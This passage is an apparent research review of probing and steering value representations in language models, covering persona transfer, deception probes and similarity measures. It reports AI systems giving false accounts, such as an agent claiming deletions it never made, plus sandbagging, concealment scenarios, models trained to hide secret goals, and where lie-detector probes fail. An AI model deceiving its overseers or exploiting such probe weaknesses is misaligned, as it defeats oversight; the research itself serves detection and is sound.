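In an earlier abstract, Gilg and colleagues called the preference representation "largely shared across personas". In the current version, they claim only that some preference information transfers across the prompted personas they tested. The weaker claim fits the evidence better, because a correlation of 0.44 leaves most of the variation unexplained and the researchers have since found a case with almost no transfer.

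In one experiment, researchers trained Qwen-3.5-122B to be a sadist, so that the character was in the weights and did not depend on a prompt. The probe trained on the default assistant had a correlation of 0.94 with the assistant's preferences but −0.10 with the sadist's. The probe trained on the sadist had a correlation of 0.71 with the sadist's preferences but only 0.05 with the assistant's. Preferences were therefore readable in both contexts, but neither probe could predict them in the other context.

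This experiment differs from the one on Gemma in both the model and how the researchers produced the persona, so it is hard to tell which difference explains the result. On a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, Gilg and colleagues tested characters that other researchers had trained into the weights. For one trained to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice, preferences correlated at −0.14 with the original model's, but the original model's probe still predicted them with a correlation of +0.25. So training a character into the weights doesn't always prevent transfer. This result somewhat overstates the probe's performance, however, because Gilg and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each character. They suggest that a smaller model may represent different personas' preferences in a shared space, while a larger one has room to keep them separate. Testing that would require the same personas,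 produced in the same way, in models of several sizes.

Even the result on Damien Kross has not been stable. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like* reported a correlation of −0.16 for the default probe tested on this character in Gemma, using an earlier set of tasks and a slightly different layer and token. A probe fitted on another villain reached 0.68. A single cell of a transfer table may therefore depend on choices that have little to do with whether two personas share a value.

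Steering gives stronger evidence that the personas share a preference direction, at least in Gemma. Gilg and colleagues steered the evil persona, Damien Kross, toward either a benign or a harmful task by strengthening the Assistant's preference direction on that task's tokens. Steering him toward a benign task should not have worked if the direction simply made Gemma obey its persona prompt. The direction also affected behavior beyond task choice, since adding it throughout a conversation raised the default assistant's compliance with harmful requests from 0% to 65%.

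The earlier report had found a much smaller effect, a shift of about 17 percentage points on tasks where the model was already undecided. One likely reason is that its direction came from layer 31, where preferences are easy to read, while steering in the later experiments worked best between layers 17 and 26 and had little effect above layer 35. In the later experiments, the researchers chose their strongest setting after seeing the results on the same 150 pairs of tasks, so the near-total control they report may be somewhat overstated.

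### Different ways of making the training examples

Personas change the model's circumstances, but a probe can also fail because researchers produced its test examples differently from its training examples. Training a probe for a behavior usually requires pairs of similar conversations, one that exhibits the behavior and one that doesn't. Jao and Lampinen compared four ways of making the conversation without the behavior. They tested each probe on pairs made in all four ways, using two sizes of Gemma 3.

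| How they made the matching conversation | AUROC on the same kind of pair | Mean AUROC on the other three kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Return to an earlier turn and generate a new continuation | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| Make a small edit to the response | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Have another model write the response | 0.94 | 0.51 |
| Generate the response under a different system prompt | 0.94 | 0.43 |

Choosing a method by its score on its own test set would have meant picking one of the two that transferred worst. Jao and Lampinen think these probes learned shortcuts. When another model wrote the contrasting responses, the probe could use differences in writing style. When the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) differed, the probe could use response length. The two probes scored 0.35 and 0.32 when tested on each other's pairs, which is worse than guessing. This can happen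 if a shortcut reverses in the new data, for instance if responses with the behavior are longer in one set and shorter in the other.

Small edits leave a probe fewer shortcuts. The probe trained on edited responses scored only 0.66 on edited pairs, but 0.90 on pairs in which another model wrote the contrasting response. The low score may therefore mean that edited pairs are hard to tell apart, rather than that the probe is bad.

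Training on a mix of the four kinds of pair gave better results than training on any one kind. With a quarter of the training data from each kind, the mean AUROC across the four test sets was 0.72, compared to 0.61 for the best single kind. This is probably because a shortcut such as length predicts the label in only part of a mixed set, while a feature of the behavior itself predicts it throughout. But the comparison favors the mixture, because its training data included every kind of pair in the test sets. A stricter test would be to train on three kinds and test on the fourth.

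Gilg and colleagues ran a test of that sort with personas. They kept the training set at 2,000 tasks but spread it over more personas, and tested on a persona they had left out. The average correlation rose from 0.49 with one training persona to 0.71 with four. Because the amount of data stayed the same and the test persona was new, this is better evidence that mixing leads to a probe that generalizes. They raise the same concern about deception probes, because developers have to fit them on a particular range of personas and a model that deceives people in deployment may be playing a very different persona.

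Researchers can also vary which values are in conflict. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) studied conflicts among ten values, such as honesty against helpfulness or privacy against autonomy, in five models. It combined directions fitted on some pairs of values into a probe for a pair that had no labels. Average AUROC on these new pairs ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across the models. The method worked best for conflicts that involved helpfulness or autonomy. It was less reliable for conflicts between two protective values, which had few related pairs to build on. What a probe learns from one conflict is evidently only partly useful for another.

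### Information that the model does not use

Gilg and colleagues' results suggest that information that transfers between contexts may still have little effect on what the model does. In Qwen-3.5-122B, the probe predicted preferences better than in Gemma, but steering along its direction had about a fifteenth of the effect. This was a pilot with ten pairs of tasks, and they note that Qwen sends each token through only some of its components, which can weaken this kind of steering.

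The other result is from Gemma, where steering did work. The researchers removed the preference direction from every token and measured the choices again. At least 98% of the choices stayed the same, even at the layer where steering had the strongest effect. Removing a random direction changed more of them. Gemma can evidently choose without the preference direction, perhaps because it spreads the computation over many others. Removing one direction out of 5,376 may also be too small a change to matter, but then it is odd that removing a random one had a larger effect.

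Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Represented but Not Used*, found a similar gap in models acting as agents. They use "value" in the reinforcement learning sense, to mean the expected return from an action, not what the model favors in general. They tested two Qwen models and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B in a navigation game and a simulated web shop. In the game, the model moves through a 5 × 5 grid and sees only the neighboring cells, but the prompt lists the obstacles found so far. They defined the value of a move by the length of the shortest remaining path to the goal, given what the model had seen, and fitted a probe to predict the values of all four moves.

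The probe identified the best move in about 98% or more of the positions, but the models often chose another one. Depending on the model, the probe was right and the model's choice wrong in 34% to 58% of positions, while the reverse happened in less than 2%. In the shop, the researchers estimated the value of clicking on a product by averaging the model's final rewards over 40 continuations. The probe was right and the model wrong in 40% to 44% of product pairs. The models' choices were correct only about half the time.

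As with Othello-GPT, the probe might be doing the calculation instead of the model, since Luo and colleagues could also read the map of obstacles from the activations, with over 96% of cells correct. But the probe is linear, and it succeeded in positions where an obstacle forces a detour and the straight-line distance to the goal is misleading. A weighted sum can't easily account for detours unless the model has already done some of the calculation. The models therefore probably compute something close to these values, though the probe alone can't prove it.

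Steering along the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. The researchers had more success with a method based on how activations naturally change. They compared grid prompts that differed only in whether one cell was blocked, and learned what change in the activations accompanies a given change in the values. This change can differ from the probe's direction. For example, suppose an activation is $(v + n, n)$, where $v$ is the value and $n$ is irrelevant. A probe must subtract the second number from the first to read $v$, so its weights are $(1, -1)$. But when $v$ rises by 1, the activation changes by $(1, 0)$. Steering along the probe's weights would also lower the second number, which a change in value never does by itself, and later layers may not respond to such an activation as they would to a real change in value.

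Steering with the natural changes shifted choices more consistently, especially in later layers. It raised the smaller Qwen model's success rate in the grid from 14% to 30%, and the larger one's average reward in the shop from 0.36 to 0.45. A failure to steer along a probe's weights is therefore weak evidence that a model doesn't use the information the probe reads. The new method is also ambiguous, because blocking a cell changes the model's representation of the map as well as of the values. The steering may work partly by making the model act as if an obstacle were in its way.

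## Deception probes from instructed lies to agent transcripts

Researchers have tested probe transfer more for honesty than for any other value, mostly because they want a lie detector that works wherever people use a model. Good training examples are scarce because models seldom lie without pressure. Researchers therefore usually instruct a model to lie, fit a probe to the resulting activations, and test the probe where the model deceives without being instructed to.

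Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) introduced the best-known version of this design in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. As Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) explain in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, the method inserts a simple statement, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", as the model's reply under two system prompts. One begins "Pretend you are an honest person", and the other replaces "honest" with "deceptive". The method then fits a probe to distinguish the two prompts from the activations on the reply, leaving out its last five tokens. At "The blue whale is the", the model has not yet reached "largest" or "smallest", so the probe can't use the truth of the statement and has to rely on how the instruction changed the activations.

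The test sets included scenarios in which a model conceals insider trading or deliberately underperforms on a safety evaluation (sandbagging). The probe's AUROC on these test sets was above 0.96. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also reported that it detected at least 96% of deceptive responses at a 1% false-positive rate.

That detection rate was too high. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold from the scores of individual tokens, although the probe scores a response by averaging over its tokens. With the threshold set on averages, the probe detected 73.2% of deceptive responses. The correction does not affect the AUROC scores.

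Probes have scored lower on other models. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) trained a probe on role-playing examples from the original study, using Llama-3.1-8B. The probe's AUROC was 0.874 and 0.706 on two insider-trading sets and 0.606 on sandbagging. Limiting the probe to components of the activations that seemed relevant to deception raised the second insider-trading score from 0.706 to 0.881, so the ordinary probe had apparently mixed useful information with information that did not transfer. Natarajan and colleagues used the original pair of prompts on Gemma 2 9B and got 0.518 on sandbagging, barely better than guessing. Both models are fairly small, which may explain part of the drop. Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on 31 models and found that they generally worked better on the more capable ones, at least for lies induced by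 a prompt.

### Lies that nobody asked for

Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, tested transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception in both directions on Llama-3.1-70B. Each scenario gave the model a fact and a question about it. In the instructed version, Luikham told the model to answer honestly or deceptively. The spontaneous version contained only an incentive to deceive. In one example, the model compiles safety logs for a factory where a failed guard has led to an injury, and reporting the failure will bring heavy fines. A second language model judged whether each spontaneous reply was honest, fabricated something or omitted something.

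A probe trained on spontaneous deception had a balanced accuracy of 0.98 on instructed responses. Balanced accuracy is the average of a probe's accuracy on honest responses and its accuracy on deceptive ones. A probe trained on instructed deception reached 0.89 on spontaneous responses, compared to 0.93 for a probe trained on spontaneous responses. The 0.89 is the highest result among the layers and token positions Luikham tried. In one run, the same probe did no better than guessing at layer 25 but scored 0.87 at layer 35.

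The asymmetry was much larger when the probes also had to identify the type of deception. The spontaneous probe correctly classified all of the instructed fabrications and 92% of the instructed omissions, while the instructed probe correctly classified only 16% of the spontaneous fabrications and 39% of the spontaneous omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that can detect them can easily detect blatant cases too. The labels may also matter, because a response in the instructed data counts as deceptive if the prompt asked for deception, and a probe can therefore get a perfect score by detecting the request. Spontaneous prompts contain no such request, so a probe trained on them has to detect something else.

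In the steering experiments, the asymmetry was mostly reversed, with the instructed direction usually having the stronger effect. The judge rated fabrication from 0 to 100, and responses to the spontaneous prompts averaged 6 without steering. Adding the fabrication direction from instructed prompts raised the average to 85, while adding the one from spontaneous prompts raised it to only 46. When Luikham instructed the model to fabricate, the average was above 90. Subtracting the instructed direction lowered it to 7, and subtracting the spontaneous direction lowered it to 38. Adding or subtracting random directions had little effect. For omissions on spontaneous prompts, however, the spontaneous direction worked slightly better than the instructed one.

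The best places to detect deception also differed from the best places to control it. The table shows results for spontaneous prompts, with both the probe and the steering direction taken from spontaneous examples. The omission score without steering was 49.7.

| Source of the activations | Probe's balanced accuracy | Omission score after steering toward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 0.53 | 14.0 |
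| Tokens of the response | 0.93 | 55.2 |

The probe could barely predict deception from the last token of the prompt, but steering with the direction from that token made the model much more forthcoming. Steering with the direction from the response suppressed omissions no better than a random direction, although it could still increase them. The prompt direction may work because averaging cancels much of the noise, so the difference between two averages can reveal a tendency too faint to classify any single prompt. Activations on the response may also reflect the wording of a deceptive answer, which results from the deception rather than causing it.

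The directions from the two settings had cosine similarities of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission over the response tokens, but only 0.05 and 0.01 at the last prompt token. Unrelated directions would score about 0.01. So the last-token directions, which controlled deception best in both settings, were almost at right angles. This comparison is loose because the similarities come from layer 35, while Luikham steered layers 19 to 32. If it holds up, the model can produce the same lie through more than one internal mechanism.

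A model can also learn to lie through training. Cooney and colleagues trained models to act on a secret and deny it. One such model treats its user as a woman, using feminine endings when it translates the user's words into French, but claims to know nothing about the user's gender. On these models, the median balanced accuracy of the Goldowsky-Dill probe design was 0.52, down from 0.85 on prompted lies. Its AUROC fell less, from 0.91 to 0.75, so the probe's scores still partly separated lies from honest responses, even though its threshold did little better than chance.

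The researchers then used a prompt instead of training to make a model keep the gender secret, and the probe still did poorly, so the kind of lie alone seems to be enough to make it fail. A second probe, which reads activations at the model's answer to the question "did you lie?", scored 0.85 on the prompted secret but had a median of 0.65 on the trained models, so training itself seems to have made the lies harder for this probe to recognize.

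These failures count against a common representation of lying only if the models were lying. A model trained to deny something may come to believe the denial, or may repeat it automatically. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that earlier studies had trained to deceive and found little evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they claimed. For their own models, they kept only the responses in which the written reasoning mentioned the secret. This check is imperfect because the models had been trained on reasoning that did so.

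### One deceptive intent or many

Natarajan and colleagues took 16 types of deception from a 1991 book on human performance, including white lies, evasion, forgery and pretense. For each type, they had a language model write an honest and a dishonest system prompt. They then trained a probe on Gemma 2 9B from each pair of prompts, using the same factual statements as replies every time. If each type has its own representation, the probe trained on that type should detect it better than the other probes do.

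They tested this on artificial conversations for each of the 16 types. The matched probe ranked in the top three for 8 types. Random ranking would put about three matched probes that high, so the probes did learn something specific. But for the other eight types, at least three probes for different types did better than the matched one. The matched probe beat the generic "deceptive person" probe for 12 of the 16 types.

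On ten existing datasets, the generic probe had an average AUROC of 0.689. The best single alternative, chosen on separate validation examples, averaged 0.721. Choosing the best of the 16 probes separately for each dataset gave an average of 0.797, but that figure is inflated because the researchers chose after seeing the results. When they chose the best probe on half of a dataset, it was also the best on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% expected by chance.

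The same study provides good evidence for a common signal. The scores of six probes, including those for white lies, evasion and forgery, had an average pairwise correlation of 0.85. Hierarchical clustering put the 16 types into four groups, with counterfeiting in a group by itself. Many probes easily detected several types, including evasion and hoaxes. Natarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their probes may partly capture a shared intent to deceive. They tested individual types only on Gemma. On a second model, Llama-3.3-70B, they confirmed only that the choice of system prompt accounts for about 71% of the variation in probe performance.

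The correlations could also come from something the training prompts share besides deception. In one test conversation, the model plays a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation, and a customer asks about the software faults behind the 737 MAX crashes. The model answered truthfully. The generic probe flagged the answer as deceptive, but the probe for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the generic probe may flag honest answers as deceptive when the assigned role calls for a lie. The generic probe also flagged harmless fiction.

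Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) report an even worse failure in *Beyond Liars' Bench*. They trained five kinds of probe on examples of lies and tested them on Mistral-Small-3.1-24B. In one test set, a user asks whether the model knows how to carry out a hazardous task, and the model falsely denies it. Every probe had an AUROC between 0.12 and 0.19, so the lies usually scored as more honest than the true answers. A probe trained on half of this set, with a follow-up question added, reached about 0.95 on the other half, which shows that the activations did contain the information needed to detect the lies.

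Moustafa and colleagues conclude that the model represents these denials in the opposite way to ordinary fabrications. A shortcut like the ones Jao and Lampinen found would explain the result more simply. Denying dangerous knowledge sounds much like a sincere refusal, so a probe that had learned to associate cautious language with honesty would score this set backward. The scores on Gemma-2-27B were closer to chance, which also makes a general reversal less likely.

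*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) proposes that both readings are right, because general and domain-specific directions exist in the same model. In its experiments, general directions were useful for detection across domains, but specific ones steered behavior better. (It also found that training a model to be an assistant separates sycophantic lies further from other kinds.) One explanation it offers for the steering result is that the general directions are only sums of specific ones. Suppose forgery raises the first entry of an activation and white lies raise the second. A probe with weights (1, 1) detects both, although the model has no feature for deception in general. If we steered along (1, 1) to affect one kind of lie, half the change would be to the other kind's feature.

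A probe that detects every kind of lie is weaker evidence for a common feature than it seems. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) came closest to building one. It assembled 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of examples, mostly short conversations in which the assistant either tells the truth or contradicts something established earlier. Probes trained on this collection transferred to hidden goals and politically censored answers, which a reader could not identify as lies from the transcript alone. Performance in agent tests was still improving when the training data ran out. Training on such varied examples removes many shortcuts, but it also allows a probe to add up 28 partly separate signals instead of finding one common feature.

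Overall, the evidence best fits a mixture. Luikham's similarity of about 0.5 and the correlated probes on Gemma both suggest a substantial common part, but it is not enough for reliable transfer, and nobody has shown that all of it concerns deception.

### False reports by agents

The lies in these studies are mostly answers to questions, but agents can also mislead people about what they have done. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on everyday tasks in simulated applications, such as returning a purchase or cleaning up an inbox, while a notice, a broken tool or a usage limit made the task harder. In one Gmail task, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached its search limit and deleted nothing, but reported that it had deleted every eligible thread. A language-model judge compared each report with the record of the agent's actions and labeled misleading reports as falsification,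 concealment or equivocation, without trying to establish the agent's intent.

Zhang and colleagues then trained a linear probe for each label and tested the probes on runs by Gemini models. They had no access to Gemini's activations, so they replayed the transcripts through a different model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and recorded its activations. They scored each run by the highest probe score on any token the agent had written.

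| Probe | AUROC | Caught at 1% false positives | At 2% | At 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| All three combined | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

An AUROC of 0.979 looks excellent, but at the strictest setting the falsification probe caught only 7 of 37 deceptive runs. Both numbers can be right because AUROC is an average over every possible false-positive rate,

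$$\text{AUROC} = \int_0^1 D(f)\,df,$$

where $D(f)$ is the share of deceptive runs the probe catches when it wrongly flags a share $f$ of the honest ones. Rates below 1% make up only a hundredth of this range. A probe that caught nothing below 1% and everything above it would still have an AUROC of 0.99.

Even a 1% false-alarm rate often matters, because deception can be rare. For two of the nine models, the judge found deception in only about 2% of runs. Out of 10,000 such runs, 200 would be deceptive, and a probe that caught 18.9% of them while flagging 1% of the honest runs would produce 38 correct alarms and 98 false ones. The balance could be worse in practice, because Zhang and colleagues set their thresholds so that 1% of neutral turns, rather than runs, would trigger an alarm. An average run has 16 turns and one flagged turn is enough to flag the run, so the probe would usually flag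 more than 1% of honest runs.

A second weakness, obscured by combining the labels, is that the scores almost entirely reflect outright false claims. The combined test had 39 deceptive runs and the falsification test had 37, so at most two runs involved concealment or equivocation without a false claim.

The probes' training data also included agent transcripts, so the experiment doesn't show whether a probe for instructed lies would transfer to agents. Hollinsworth and colleagues came closer to testing this by reading the activations of the agent itself, after instructing it to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each tool call, they added a question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?", supplied the answers "Yes" and "No" in turn, and compared the probe's scores. Their best AUROC was 0.987 on one set of agent tasks and 0.980 on another. At a 1% false-positive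 rate, the best probe for each agent also detected more of the hidden activity than a language model reading the transcript. Information about falsehood in ordinary conversations therefore carries over to tool use when the probe has enough training data and the agent is asked a direct question.

### Recognizing lies and being honest

A deception probe distinguishes honest responses from deceptive ones, so if it transfers between contexts, the lies in those contexts have something in common. Transfer doesn't measure honesty as a value, which is the tendency not to lie. A probe could transfer perfectly between chat and tool use even in a model that lies constantly, if the model represents all its lies in the same way.

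In Hollinsworth and colleagues' agent tests, the researchers wrote the denial themselves. The probe could detect that "No" was false given what the agent had done, but the agent had not chosen to deny anything. Such a result concerns whether the model knows the truth, which honest and dishonest models both need to know. In AgentDecept, Gemini produced the deceptive reports, but the activations come from GLM-4.7-Flash. They show that GLM-4.7-Flash can represent another model's report as false, but they give no direct information about why Gemini made it.

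A model's beliefs may depend on the context. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained a model to steer business customers toward a fictional cloud provider and to deny doing so, while behaving normally with free users. Their probe separated the model's denials to business customers from honest ones with an AUROC of 0.997, but it rarely flagged the same denial when the model gave it to free users. The researchers suggest that the persona for free users, in some sense, believes it has no such goal. If so, a probe could give very different readings in the two contexts even if the model were equally honest in both.

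Luikham's steering experiments bear more directly on honesty as a trait because the same direction changed how often the model deceived both with and without an instruction. However, they involve only one model and include no ablation tests. Both settings were short exchanges with the relevant fact in the prompt. An agent that reports deletions it never made might be concealing a failure, or it might have lost track of what it did. A direction that suppresses lies in conversation would address only the concealment.

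## Measuring how similar two value representations are

Luikham's directions for instructed and spontaneous fabrication had a cosine similarity of 0.52 over the response tokens. To judge whether that is high, we need to know what cosine similarity doesn't measure, and what values to expect for unrelated directions and for two estimates of the same direction.

### Three measures

For two directions $u$ and $v$, cosine similarity is

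$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}.$$

Cosine similarity divides by the lengths of the two directions, so a harm direction that is twice as long in English as in French can still score 1. If the directions are differences in means, adding the same vector to every activation in one context doesn't change the score either, because it cancels in the subtraction. Rotating the activations in one context changes the score. Cosine similarity therefore tests whether a property varies along the same line in both contexts.

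*Representational similarity analysis* (RSA) compares the relations among a set of items. Researchers present the same items, such as twenty requests, in both contexts. They measure the distance between the activations for every pair of items in each context, then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\text{RSA} = \operatorname{corr}_{i<j}\big(\|x_i - x_j\|,\ \|y_i - y_j\|\big),$$

where $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the activations for item $i$ in the two contexts. Suppose that in English the requests about murder and arson are close together and both are far from a request about jaywalking. A high RSA score means that the French versions have roughly the same arrangement.

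*Linear centered kernel alignment* (CKA) is similar but uses dot products. Researchers subtract the average activation in each context, then compute $K_{ij} = x_i \cdot x_j$ and $L_{ij} = y_i \cdot y_j$ for every pair of items:

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}}.$$

This is the cosine similarity between two tables of dot products, each read as one long list. It ranges from 0 to 1.

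RSA and CKA ignore scale and constant shifts, and unlike the cosine they also ignore rotation. Suppose three requests of increasing harmfulness have the activations (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 0) in chat, and (0, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 2) in tool use. The distances between requests are the same in both contexts, so RSA and CKA are both 1. But the two harm directions are at right angles, and a chat probe that uses only the first coordinate would give all three tool requests the same score.

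Ignoring rotation makes sense when comparing two models, because the order of a network's neurons is arbitrary. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of such measures, caution that it doesn't make sense when the dimensions already have fixed meanings. A similar problem arises when comparing two contexts within one model, because the later layers apply the same weights in both. A layer that uses the first number to detect harm would miss harm in the tool requests. A CKA of 1 shows that the requests are arranged the same way relative to one another in both contexts, but the same later computation may not work on both representations.

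A second problem is that RSA and CKA compare everything that distinguishes the items, including their topic and length. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge*, grouped a model's activations on moral sentences without labels. The groups barely matched the kinds of moral concern in the sentences, with an agreement score of at most 0.032, where 1 is a perfect match. Probes could still easily identify each kind of concern. So two contexts could have a high CKA because the model represents topics the same way in both, even if it represents a value differently.

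### Low cosine and good transfer

Suppose the average harmful and harmless activations differ by (3, 4, 0) in one context and by (3, 0, 4) in another. Both differences have length 5 and their dot product is 9, so their cosine similarity is 9/25 = 0.36, which corresponds to an angle of about 69 degrees.

Now add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to every dimension. A probe along the first difference has the weights (0.6, 0.8, 0). In the second context, it puts the averages of the two classes 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 apart. The weights have length 1, so the noise in the probe's scores also has a standard deviation of 1, and the classes are 1.8 standard deviations apart. If we subtract a random harmless score from a random harmful one, the result averages 1.8 and has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}$. The probe's AUROC is the chance that this result is positive, which for normally distributed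 noise is

$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{1.8}{\sqrt{2}}\right) \approx 0.90.$$

Low cosine and good transfer are therefore compatible. In general, if the class difference in the new context has length $\ell$, the angle between the directions is $\theta$, and the noise along the probe has standard deviation $\sigma$, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ell \cos\theta}{\sigma\sqrt{2}}\right).$$

A large class difference can make up for a small cosine. With the same cosine of 0.36 but a class difference of length 1 instead of 5, the AUROC would be only 0.60. This may help explain why probes for different personas in Gemma transferred moderately well even though their weights had an average cosine of only 0.09.

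A low cosine matters more for steering. If a researcher adds 5 units along the first direction in the second context, the activation moves only 1.8 units along the second context's harm direction and about 4.7 units at right angles to it. Most of the change is irrelevant to harm or has side effects. A low cosine is therefore a better reason to doubt that two contexts share a cause than to doubt that they share information.

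### What to compare a score with

Two random directions in a space with many dimensions are nearly at right angles. Their absolute cosine is typically about $1/\sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the number of dimensions, or about 0.016 for activations with 4,096 entries. A cosine of 0.1 is far above that, but directions for unrelated concepts can also easily exceed this baseline. Activations vary much more along some lines than others, and directions estimated from them tend to lie along those lines.

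Directions for unrelated concepts are a better baseline, provided researchers construct them the same way as the value directions. Reblitz-Richardson found directions for six non-moral properties, including tense, topic and sentiment. The average cosine between these directions was 0.013 when each property had its own matched neutral sentences, and 0.53 when all six shared a single set of 40 neutral statements.

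A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Let $a$ and $b$ be the average activations for two concepts and $n$ the average for the neutral statements. If all three have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, then

$$\cos(a - n,\ b - n) = \frac{n \cdot n}{\sqrt{2}\,\sqrt{2}} = 0.5.$$

The concepts here share only the neutral statements. The same could happen when researchers compare two contexts, if they subtract one set of harmless examples from the harmful examples in both.

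There is also an upper limit, which Rodríguez and colleagues estimated by splitting their chat examples in half. To find the limit when both contexts are noisy, suppose two independent estimates from context A have a cosine of $\rho_A$, and two from context B have a cosine of $\rho_B$. If the noise in all of them is unrelated, then

$$\text{observed cosine} \approx \text{true cosine} \times \sqrt{\rho_A\,\rho_B}.$$

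When both contexts have a split-half reliability of 0.5, their measured similarity would be only about 0.5 even if their directions were exactly the same. Splitting a sample slightly overstates this effect of noise, because each half gives a noisier estimate than the full sample.

Small samples have the opposite effect on CKA. *Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) shows that CKA has no unbiased estimator. The usual formula tends to be too high, partly because it includes each item's dot product with itself. The error can be very large for language models. If the activations in both contexts are independent random noise, CKA comes out at about $N/(N + M)$, where $M$ is the number of items and $N$ is the number of entries per activation. With 100 prompts and 4,096 entries, two unrelated sets of noise would score 0.98.

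The bias is smaller for real activations, which vary along fewer dimensions, but a high CKA from a few hundred prompts is still weak evidence of similarity on its own. Shuffling the items in one context and recomputing the score gives a baseline with much the same bias. Xiong and colleagues propose a related distance without CKA's normalization, and its square does have an unbiased estimator. Some older measures are even less suitable. They are unaffected by any invertible linear transformation, including stretching, and Klabunde and colleagues note critics' objection that they rate practically any two representations as equivalent when there are more dimensions than items.

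### Six moral foundations

According to moral foundations theory, people's moral judgments draw on several partly separate concerns. The version that Reblitz-Richardson tested in August 2026 has six: care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. The directions for all six should nearly coincide if a model only detects that a text is about morality, and should be at right angles if it represents them as unrelated.

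Reblitz-Richardson trained a probe for each foundation on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model, using 32 moral sentences per probe, each paired with a neutral sentence of similar length, structure and topic. In the middle and late layers, the cosine between the directions for different foundations averaged between 0.23 and 0.27 and was positive for every pair. The average was 0.013 for the control concepts, and 0.06 for foundation probes fitted before the model was trained. The results were similar in a 7-billion-parameter version and in a model with a different architecture, though all three models came from the same developer.

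The foundations seem to share something that the control concepts lack, but it may be emotional charge rather than morality, since moral sentences also tend to be emotionally charged. Only one of the six control concepts, sentiment, was emotional, and testing whether emotional concepts share a component requires several of them. Reblitz-Richardson suggests testing a set of emotional but non-moral concepts, and leaves the question open.

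It is also hard to say how separate the foundations are, because each probe fitted 2,049 numbers to 64 sentences. To check stability, Reblitz-Richardson drew new samples from the 32 pairs with replacement and compared the resulting directions with the original. An average cosine above 0.8 counted as stable. But these samples reuse the original sentences, so they agree with the original partly by construction. For a difference in means, if two independent samples would give a cosine of $\rho$, a resampled direction should have a cosine with the original of about

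$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{2 - \rho}}.$$

Pure noise would score 0.71 on this check, and a score of 0.8 corresponds to a $\rho$ of only 0.44. If the probes behave similarly, two independent estimates of the care direction might have a cosine not much above 0.44. In that case, the cosine of 0.26 between different foundations should be compared with that ceiling rather than with 1, and the true overlap between foundations is probably higher than 0.26.

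The cosine between two directions also depends on the method used to find them. In the first layer, the average cosine between foundations was 0.22 for probe weights and 0.41 for differences in means. For a single foundation, the two methods gave directions with a cosine of only about 0.7, although they used the same sentences.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, describe the foundations as highly separable, based on difference-in-means directions from 14 models. However, they computed some of these directions by subtracting the average for the other foundations, which removes whatever all the foundations share. With five foundations and directions of equal length, the average cosine between them is then −0.25 whatever the model represents. Their tests on Reddit posts are better evidence. They projected the posts onto the directions, compared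 the results with human labels, and report that the models distinguish the foundations in a way that agrees with human judgments.

Reblitz-Richardson's study also includes a small comparison of the same value in two settings, with the directions estimated again from 30 short scenarios that other researchers wrote and validated, five for each foundation. The cosine between each foundation's old and new directions ranged from 0.07 for authority to 0.21 for liberty. These cosines are above the 0.016 expected of random directions, but five scenarios give a very noisy estimate, so they could be low even if the underlying directions were the same. It would be more informative to test whether the care direction from one dataset is closer to the care direction from the other than to its loyalty direction.

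The results looked much better when Reblitz-Richardson tested transfer by applying the directions from the short sentences to moral dilemmas, such as a nurse giving a dying patient an unapproved painkiller. For every foundation, the moral text scored higher than its neutral counterpart in over 95% of pairs. But cutoffs fitted on the short sentences separated moral from neutral text barely better than chance for authority and loyalty, because the scores had shifted. The pairwise result also doesn't show that the care direction detects care in particular, since all six directions share a component that any moral text might activate.

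Reblitz-Richardson then fitted new directions to the dilemmas. About 12% of a dilemma direction's squared length lay in the plane spanned by the two conflicting foundations, compared with 4% for planes spanned by two unrelated foundations. Much of the rest probably reflects the difference between a story and a plain statement. When Reblitz-Richardson kept only the part of each direction that lay in the space spanned by all six foundations, dilemmas grouped with the foundations they involved.

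### Schwartz's circle of values

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged human values in a circle. Compatible values, such as benevolence and universalism, are close together, and conflicting values are on opposite sides. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether steering vectors for 20 values have the same arrangement. Neighboring values are 18 degrees apart on the circle, so the predicted similarity of two values $k$ steps apart is $\cos(18° \times k)$. This is 0.95 for neighbors and −1 for opposites.

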